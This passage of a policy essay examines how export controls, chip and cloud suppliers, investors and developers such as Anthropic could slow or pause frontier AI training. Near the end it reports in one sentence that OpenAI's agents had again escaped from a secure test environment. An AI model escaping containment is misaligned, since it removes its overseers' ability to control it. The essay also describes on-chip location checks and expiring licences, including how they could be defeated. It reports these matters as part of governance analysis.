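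The Bureau of Industry and Security announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect four days later. Its main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to a company based in China or another embargoed country. A data centre's owner also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later. Centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

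The limit is 12 million TPP, summed across sites networked to work as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule covers foreign-made equipment even if only a small part of it is American. The table compares the limit with two other amounts of computing, at 15,800 TPP per chip.

| Computing | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the limit |
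|---|---|---|---|
| The November 2026 limit | About 760 H100s | 12 million | 1 |
| The cluster on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| A cluster of 100,000 H100s | 100,000 | 1.6 billion | 130 |

A customer who ran 760 H100s for 90 days, at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second each, could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ calculations. GPT-6 Astra's training took about 400 times as many. The limit therefore covers training far below the frontier, as long as the supplier knows who the customer is.

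The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of re-export to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files certain reports. OpenAI could thus equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence and train any model there, while a Malaysian company would need a licence for the chips in a much smaller data centre.

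One exemption does depend on what the computing is for. A Chinese company may keep renting chips abroad to run commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media show their users. BIS decided that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. This is the closest the controls come to separating one kind of AI work from another, but a data centre operator may struggle to confirm that a customer uses the chips for nothing else.

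The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so companies may challenge them. It is too soon to know whether the rule has reduced Chinese training.

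### How far the controls have held China back

Chinese developers have said that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's knowledge of the world partly to having less training compute than its leading competitors. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

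These statements are fairly credible, even though a shortage is a convenient excuse for finishing second, because they contradict the Chinese government's message that the country can manage without American chips.

In May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the computing clusters Epoch AI had counted, and China had 15%. Epoch AI had counted only a minority of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners have good reason to hide theirs, so the true gap may be smaller than fivefold.

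The gap between Chinese and American models is much narrower than the gap in compute suggests. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If compute were all that mattered, a developer with one-fifth of the leader's compute would be about 13 months behind, because training compute is growing about 4.3-fold a year. National totals are only a rough guide to what one developer can use, but Chinese developers seem to have made up for some of the shortage by training models more efficiently, learning from published research and renting machines abroad.

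Nobody knows how large the lag would have been without the controls. Furman and colleagues could compare stem cell research with a similar field that the Bush policy had not touched, but there is no comparable group of Chinese AI companies with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. American companies already had a lead in 2022 and have spent far more since. Given what the developers say, the controls have probably added to the lag, but the full seven months cannot be attributed to them.

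Chinese chips have filled part of the gap. Huawei's leading AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, approached Nvidia's H100 in raw computing speed, but its software was less mature and Huawei could not make enough chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. The controls have helped Huawei find buyers, since Chinese developers who might have preferred Nvidia had to consider a domestic supplier. In the long run, this could weaken the control over supply that the restrictions depend on.

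A delay in one country is a small gain for someone who thinks frontier training is dangerous wherever it happens. China's best models still reach each level of ability within about a year of the American ones, and the United States has not slowed down.

### Smuggling

Some restricted chips reach China illegally. On 16 November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) announced that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. Prosecutions reveal only the schemes that investigators have found. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If each was as powerful as an H100,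 140,000 chips would provide about 8% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, which is a lot for one Chinese developer but a modest addition for the whole country.

The most prominent investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia and that Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation.

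The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but the joint statement does not accuse Megaspeed of any specific crime.

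Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases. The police warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company, and Singapore has barred her from returning. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people besides Huang.

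The allegation that Megaspeed diverted chips to China remains unproven, and the company says its business is lawful. In late November, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The hardware included a rack of one of Nvidia's most powerful products, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). But Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, says Bloomberg traced the rack to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. The Chinese firm that offered the rack as security for a loan described its dealings with Megaspeed as ordinary business. The report is good evidence that restricted hardware reached China, but weaker evidence that Megaspeed sent it.

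Separately, some American officials suspect that Alice Huang had ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, and Reuters could not verify it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned on 12 November after reports of an affair between them, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump said the attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang.

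On 1 December, Jensen Huang told two House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Two days later, he told the Senate only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Hanson (2026) points out in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that evidence of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second statement.

### Would a chip company refuse on its own?

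Nvidia can refuse a customer, as it did when it stopped selling to Megaspeed. But it stopped the month after federal investigators asked for its records. The episode shows Nvidia responding to the government, and there is no sign that it would have acted on its own.

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully. He did not present the company as a judge of what its chips are for. He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. This assurance is narrow, because a company that asks its customers few questions is unlikely to suspect many of them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), written by the committee's Republican majority, criticizes him for being unable to recall what checks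 Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or how many chips it had sold there. It also contrasts his acknowledgment that he had seen reports of smuggling with his 2025 statement that there was no evidence of diversion.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling its chips. It designed three products to stay just inside the limits of successive rules, which was legal and to be expected of a company with shareholders. When Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use as planned. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* that Huang also argued against tighter controls in his statement to the House. He may be right that the world is better off building on American chips, but Nvidia would benefit from that too.

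Refusing an American frontier developer would be even harder for Nvidia. It would lose one of its largest buyers, probably to Google or AMD, and damage companies it has invested in. Nvidia would also need to know what the developer intended to train, and a chip seller knows much less about that than the cloud provider running the chips. No chip company is publicly known to have turned down a lawful customer because it thought a model would be dangerous.

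Since the scandal, Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, and its board has a new committee on export controls. These changes help Nvidia obey the government's rules and may well lead it to catch more smugglers, but they give it no new reason to object to training that the rules allow.

### Limits built into the chip

Engineers and policy researchers have proposed ways to keep some control over a chip after its sale.

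A location check would show roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without obtaining the key.

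An expiring licence would be a stricter control. The chip would carry a counter and run only for a set time or number of calculations, then stop or slow down until it received a new licence signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. A regulator could therefore require a project to win approval at each stage before it received more computing.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced location-checking software, initially for its Blackwell chips. Installation is optional, so the software will not catch customers who decline it to hide where their chips are. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate that the company has now deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory on exported chips.

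Expiring licences need more work. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, 2024) found that leading chips already had many of the necessary parts, such as protected keys and checks that the chip is running approved software. Intel already sells server processors with features that customers can pay to unlock later. But these parts were not designed to resist government engineers who can work on a chip in their own laboratory for years. A regulator would also need a secure way to issue millions of licences, and the scheme would not affect older chips without the counter.

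A location check can show that a chip has left Singapore, and an expiring licence can stop the chip from working, but neither shows what the chip is computing. Someone still has to decide that a particular training run should not go ahead.

### Reaching a training run at home

Export law does not cover Nvidia's sale of chips to an OpenAI data centre in Texas. Congress could require a licence for domestic sales, but it would have to solve several problems that do not arise with export controls on China.

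One question is how to decide which buyers need permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks mainly at where a company has its headquarters, which it can usually establish from ownership records. A rule against dangerous training would have to define which training is dangerous. Officials have repeatedly revised their definition of dangerous virus research since 2014, even though they had decades of experience with viruses. The size of a training run would be easier to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Developers can also split a run across several sites and suppliers, so the rule would have to count the total computing used across all of them.

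The largest developers already have their machines, so stopping new deliveries would not switch off the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, which was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. It would still constrain developers fairly quickly, because they plan on rapid growth. A company that had expected to quadruple its computing power in a year would end the year with only a quarter of what it had planned. To stop a training run already under way, the government would need the cloud provider's help or chips with expiring licences.

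Google raises a further problem because it designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centers. The law would have to bind either TSMC, which makes the chips, or Google itself. Binding TSMC would require Taiwan's cooperation or an extension of American rules on foreign factories. But a government that can give Google direct orders about training could forbid the training run itself. Chip controls would then help enforce that ban, mainly against developers who tried to evade it.

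A domestic rule would also have to deal with developers who move abroad. The export controls would help, because BIS could require a licence for the chips wherever the new data centre was. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter chip licensing, penalties that no research funder could impose.

### Cost, surveillance and concentrated power

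Limits on supply affect many people who have no part in contested research. Under the November rule, data centres and chip factories around the world must investigate who owns their customers. A compulsory limit in every chip would make chips more expensive and give them another way to fail, for hospitals and weather services as well as frontier developers. These burdens seem easier to justify if the rule covers only very large clusters, as the American limit on remote access is meant to do.

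Buyers also worry about surveillance. In July 2025 the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American proposals for location tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no hidden access or "kill switches" and argued that building them in would help hackers. Nvidia's objection is weak against a simple location check, since a chip's reply time reveals little except distance, but much stronger against a chip that stops working unless a remote authority renews its licence. Someone who stole the authority's signing key could license smuggled chips, and an attacker who blocked renewals could shut down data centres across a country.

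The authority might misuse its power. Many supporters of the China controls want American officials to be able to deny chips to the Chinese military. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who attacked Nvidia's sales at the December hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), said she had not met a single American who disagreed with that aim. There is no such agreement about which American training runs are too dangerous. Officials could also use the power for other purposes, as Hegseth's threat to Anthropic's suppliers showed.

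The H200 decision points to a different kind of misuse. The government lifted a restriction it had justified on national security grounds and took a quarter of the sales proceeds. If Congress required licenses for domestic AI training, it could at least bar the licensing agency from taking a share of the sales it approves.

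## What made a single funder effective, and whether AI has one

American export controls have slowed Chinese AI developers without stopping them. The NIH took four years to wind down the chimpanzee research it supported. Both restrictions covered most of the existing supply. The main difference was that hardly anyone wanted to take over the chimpanzee experiments, while many people wanted to sell, smuggle or rent chips to China.

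### Nine cases compared

The shares in this table are rough, because few fields keep a full count of who pays for them.

| Case | Share of support controlled | Substitutes | Who owned the key assets | Grounds | Who could press the decision-maker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two monkey laboratories | All of Suomi's; about $1 million a year at Pennsylvania | Little sign of any | NIH, for Suomi's monkeys and buildings | Poor animal care; cost | Protesters, Congress | Both lost support; similar work went on elsewhere |
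| Chimpanzees | About 65% of the animals available for research | Few companies interested | NIH owned most of the animals it supported | Scientific necessity | Senators, campaigners, expert advisers | Research ended, helped by an endangered-species rule |
| Gain-of-function viruses | High for academic laboratories | Little sign of any | The laboratories | Danger | Scientists, the White House | Three-year pause, later a funding ban |
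| Embryonic stem cells | Main public funder | Donors, states, foreign partners | Universities and companies | Destruction of embryos | Voters, patients, religious groups | Output fell, then largely recovered |
| SPICE balloon and mirror bacteria | All of SPICE's grant; few possible funders for mirror bacteria | None for either so far | Not decisive | What the work might lead to | Campaigners, scientists | No flight; no known attempt to build the bacteria |
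| British AI in the 1970s | Main funder of university AI | Almost none for a decade | Council paid for computers | Poor results | The council's own advisers | Robotics shrank, then money returned |
| Public grants and computers for AI | High for universities, tiny for frontier training | Company credits and jobs | Public operators | Harm to society | Legislators, university panels | Some projects changed; no known refusals |
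| Cloud providers | Nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's machines, split among several firms | Other providers, after a delay | The providers | Breach of contract | Staff, reporters, large customers, the Pentagon | No training run known to have stopped |
| Chip export controls | Most advanced chips | Chinese chips, smuggling, rental abroad | The buyer, after the sale | National security | Congress, chip companies, China | Chinese models trail by months; American training unaffected |

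Researchers could sometimes get around a funder that supplied a large share of the money. The US government was the main public funder of both stem cell research and risky virus research. When it restricted funding, stem cell scientists found donors, while virologists mostly waited. A funder's decision was harder to escape when it also owned what the research needed, since a laboratory with a new sponsor would still have had no chimpanzees. Cloud providers have the same advantage over developers that rent their machines, but a chip company gives it up when it sells the chip.

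The funder's reason for a decision mattered mostly because it determined how many laboratories the decision affected. Dirty operating rooms were a reason to suspend one laboratory, while a test of scientific necessity applied to all of them. Cloud providers have so far acted only when a particular customer broke the terms of service. To stop a training run because training at that scale is dangerous, a provider would need a reason that applied equally to its other customers and its own models.

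Nine cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, because several usually occurred together. The NIH, for instance, had the animals, an expert report and falling demand at the same time.

### A rough estimate of a funder's power

Suppose a funder provides a share *s* of a field's funding and withdraws all of it. If others replace a fraction *r* of the lost money, the field's total funding falls by *s* − *rs*, or *s*(1 − *r*), as a fraction of what it was.

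The table gives three invented examples. The last column shows how long a field would take to regain its old size if its support grew 4.3-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the compute used to train notable AI models.

| Illustration | *s* | *r* | Field shrinks by | Time to grow back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant funder, few substitutes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | About 14 months |
| Dominant funder, many substitutes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | About 7 weeks |
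| Minor funder | 0.05 | 0 or more | At most 5% | At most 2 weeks |

The funder is equally dominant in the first two examples, but the loss is more than four times as large when substitutes are scarce. The third funder would make almost no difference even if it were completely determined. In a field growing as fast as AI, the 81% cut amounts to a delay of little more than a year, unless it also slows later growth.

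The formula wrongly treats research as proportional to money. A laboratory that loses a fifth of its budget may lose the one machine it cannot work without. The formula also assumes that other funders either step in or do nothing. If they take the withdrawal as a warning and leave too, *r* is negative and the field shrinks by more than *s*. Some of this may have happened to British robotics after Lighthill's report.

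### Why substitutes grow with time and profit

Replacement money usually arrives slowly because donors have to hear about the problem, states have to vote on the money, and researchers have to set up separate laboratories. The stem cell figures give a rough idea of the speed. Furman and colleagues put the American shortfall at nearly 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. If federal agencies had controlled 90% of the support, and the number of papers was proportional to funding, *r* would have been about a third in the first period and two-thirds in the second. The 90% is an assumption, so we can be fairly confident only about the direction of the change.

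Computing capacity also takes time to replace. A developer that lost its largest cloud provider could replace very little of that capacity within a week, but over two years it could sign new contracts and build data centres. Suppliers are therefore much better able to interrupt a training run than to prevent that kind of training permanently.

Expected profit raises *r* because investors need only believe that the research will pay, not sympathise with it. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing for its stock-market listing by talking of a $30 trillion total addressable market, meaning everything customers might conceivably spend on such products. One per cent of that would be $300 billion, about six times OpenAI's annual rate of revenue in September. The $30 trillion is a sales pitch, but an investor who believed only a small fraction of it could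 still want to buy shares.

### Two studies of technological restraint

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected cases in which people delayed or gave up a promising technology, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Maas also counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, and says they abandoned most of them.

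Maas names several features that seem to have made it easier for one party to stop: a long path to an uncertain payoff, nothing profitable to sell along the way, strong ownership by a single institution, and public aversion. The first three fit the estimate well. A government that cancels a bomb programme controls nearly all of the support, and no private investor will finish the bomb, so *s* is close to 1 and *r* close to 0. In 2022 Maas thought these features were absent or weaker in AI, and AI developers have since found a great deal to sell along the way.

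One of his cases is from AI. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. Like the British cut two decades earlier, this cut came before the research could pay for itself.

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It concludes that social norms can hold back a very valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules back them. None of these cases depended on a single funder. Climate scientists and activists largely prevented geoengineering research, legislators and safety regulators restrained nuclear power, and ethics boards discouraged challenge trials.

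A funder is therefore not the only possible source of restraint, and the study also helps explain when a funder will succeed. A strong norm lowers *r*, because a company that might have paid for the work does not want to be associated with it. This may already be true of mirror bacteria. But norms can weaken quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

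In the cases AI Impacts studied, cheaper electricity or an earlier vaccine could be worth billions to society, but the group is unsure how much of that any one company could have kept. Companies may therefore have had less to gain than those totals suggest. The group expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which is a good reason to expect more substitute funding for AI.

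It also points out that two nuclear power stations carry roughly twice the risk of one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, *s*(1 − *r*) is the wrong measure, because a funder could shrink frontier training by 81% and still fail to prevent the run that produces such a system.

### Do the chosen cases favour success?

A list of funders that stopped research leaves out the probably far larger number that heard the same objections and kept paying. The NIH, for example, continued to support other monkey experiments despite similar complaints. Historians don't write about most such refusals, so the nine cases cannot show how often a campaign aimed at a funder succeeds.

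Maas describes an opposite bias, in which people underestimate how common restraint is because they remember the dangerous weapons that were built and forget those that were only planned. They may also assume afterwards that an abandoned technology would never have worked. The two opposing biases are both plausible, but there is no reason to think they cancel out.

Timing is a more serious problem for the comparison because funders often withdraw from research that is already losing its value, as the NIH did when companies were giving up chimpanzee research. The funder then gets credit for a decline that would have happened anyway, and the low *r* partly reflects a lack of interest in the science. Stem cell research is a better guide to AI because scientists and donors thought it was about to succeed, and the funder's restriction lost its effect fastest there.

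### University AI and frontier training

A public funder could still stop many university AI projects. Suppose, for illustration, that public agencies provide 80% of the money and computing for these projects. If they withdrew it and companies replaced a quarter in the first year, university work would shrink by 60% (0.8 × 0.75). The companies' share would probably grow, since AI companies already give researchers free computing time and hire many of them. A method that a funder refused to support at a university could reappear inside a company, where the funder would have no say over it.

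The same agencies have almost no direct control over frontier training. Isambard-AI, JUPITER and NAIRR's H100-generation systems have about 30,800 chips between them. Epoch AI's estimates for five frontier developers at the end of 2025 total the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s. If the chips are roughly comparable, the public machines equal about 0.5% of that total. Closing them all would hurt hundreds of academic projects and would reduce the compute available for AI training by about as much as it grows in a day.

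No private funder has a dominant share either. Anthropic's sales now cover its computing costs, and a customer who leaves in protest is one of many. The closest equivalents to a single funder are TSMC and ASML, further down the supply chain. Their shares are large, and a rival would need years to replace them. A joint refusal by chip manufacturers could resemble the first illustration for some time, but it would affect only new chips, and it would hurt hospitals and search engines as well as frontier developers. Neither company has shown any wish to judge its customers' research, so a government would probably have to tell them whom to refuse.

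### What investors have asked for

Investors have the most influence just before they pay, and some have used it to set demanding conditions. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could cut the sum to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure by the end of the year. The condition was meant to protect SoftBank's returns, but it shows that a frontier developer will accept a deadline on a major decision when enough money depends on it.

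Open Philanthropy came closer to using a grant to make an AI developer more cautious. In 2017 it gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation wanted influence over OpenAI's approach to safety, but the board seat gave it a vote, not the power to halt a training run. By 2019 OpenAI had created a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, more than 30 times the foundation's grant.

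Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Two years later he signed an open letter asking every developer to stop training its most powerful models for at least six months. Anthropic already had his money by then, and it did not stop. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

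None of these investors made their funding conditional on holding back a model. Investment contracts are usually confidential, so a stricter one may exist. Such a contract could borrow SPICE's stage gate, with the investor releasing each part of the money only after independent evaluators had approved the previous model. A developer would have little reason to sign it while other investors offered money without the condition. The best opportunity to impose such a condition was probably before 2019, when a few wealthy people who worried about AI could still supply a large share of the money a leading laboratory needed.

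Fear of the law might make investors more cautious than an appeal to ethics would. Maas mentions that English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. If investors thought a regulator might forbid the next large training run, they would have a financial reason to ask about its safety before funding it.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

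The clearest recent act of restraint came from a developer. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of a training run. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving model capabilities to safety projects.

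*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier, so its new shareholders had already bought their shares and could do little about the decision except sell them.

At 4.3-fold annual growth, a six-week delay sets a developer back about as much as losing 15% of its compute. That is a modest sacrifice, especially since Anthropic kept selling its existing models, but it is more than any cloud provider or chip company is publicly known to have imposed on an American developer for safety reasons. Anthropic also had an advantage over any supplier because it knew what it was about to train and what work its safety teams had not finished.

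The delay's weakness is that Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. Outsiders did not set its length and cannot extend it if the safety work goes badly. Karpf, who doubts that the industry should regulate itself, thinks Amodei already has too much power over these choices. The NIH could make a laboratory prove that it had corrected its faults before funding resumed, but no one can require similar proof from Anthropic before its January start.

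Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, reports that Amodei considers self-regulation insufficient and wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests how far competition limits what a company will do alone.

### Amodei's conditions for a pause

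Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that building it safely is possible. He wants companies to slow down and legislators to limit the pace of development.

A week later he said he would support a pause if it were global and verifiable. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he called the chance of China joining "very low" but thought governments should try. He believed a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two. He considered a global slowdown more realistic, in which democracies would restrict China's access to technology and China would limit its own development because AI could threaten the Communist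 Party.

His case against a unilateral pause is largely a claim that *r* is high. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about 19% of the compute in use at the five developers it covered, so Anthropic's complete withdrawal would have cut their combined total by only that much, even if nobody had taken its place. Anthropic rents nearly all its machines, so competitors could eventually have rented many of them instead.

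The argument is less convincing against a short American pause. China's best models have trailed America's by an average of seven months, so a pause of two or three months would probably not give China the lead. Chinese developers also learn from American research and might slow down somewhat too. For a pause of a year or two, however, Amodei's demand for Chinese participation is reasonable.

Suppliers may be most useful for verification. Amodei's September plan relies on outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company. Cloud bills and chip sales would give inspectors a second source of evidence, which does not depend on the developer's honesty. They could reveal a very large training run during an agreed pause, but would help much less with a small run or with machines that a government had hidden.

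### Suppliers acting together

A joint refusal by cloud providers would both raise *s* and lower *r*, because the customer's usual alternatives would have joined the refusal. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025. If all five withdrew that compute from frontier training and others replaced a tenth of it, the compute used for frontier training would fall by 0.71 × 0.9, or about 64%, assuming that training was spread evenly across all the tracked compute.

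American competition law makes such an agreement risky. A company may generally choose its customers, but competitors who agree to refuse one may be organising an illegal boycott. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe work.

Most of the recent debate concerns developers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, discusses an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. Courts might treat it as a restriction on output, like a cartel's agreement to sell less so its members can charge more. Felstead worries that even an unfounded fear of prosecution could discourage useful cooperation, and proposes legal protection for such cooperation.

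A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 will test part of this argument. Four subscribers to AI services allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow down. They say the companies did so mainly on 12 September, when the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly endorsed Amodei's first essay. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down by itself. Public agreement with an essay seems weak evidence of a binding deal. A written pact between Amazon and Microsoft to refuse certain training runs would be much easier to challenge in court.

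The plaintiffs also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Microsoft's request for a law is therefore legally much safer than a private agreement with its competitors. Decisions that each company makes separately are safer too. For example, a week after the lawsuit, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment.

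AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, because established companies might use a safety agreement to hold back a smaller rival. Cloud providers that train their own models would be tempted to do the same if they could jointly decide whose training runs were too dangerous.

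More limited cooperation may not need an antitrust exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked competition experts about agreements between AI companies to slow the release of new capabilities. Most oppose a special exemption but would welcome official guidance. Several suggest a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it expects to challenge a proposed plan. Cloud providers could use this procedure to ask about a shared standard for checking customers, under which each provider would still decide whom to serve.

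American permission would not protect a joint refusal everywhere. Constantin (2026) observes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that there is nobody in Europe to ask for a similar waiver, and the largest American cloud companies also run data centres there.
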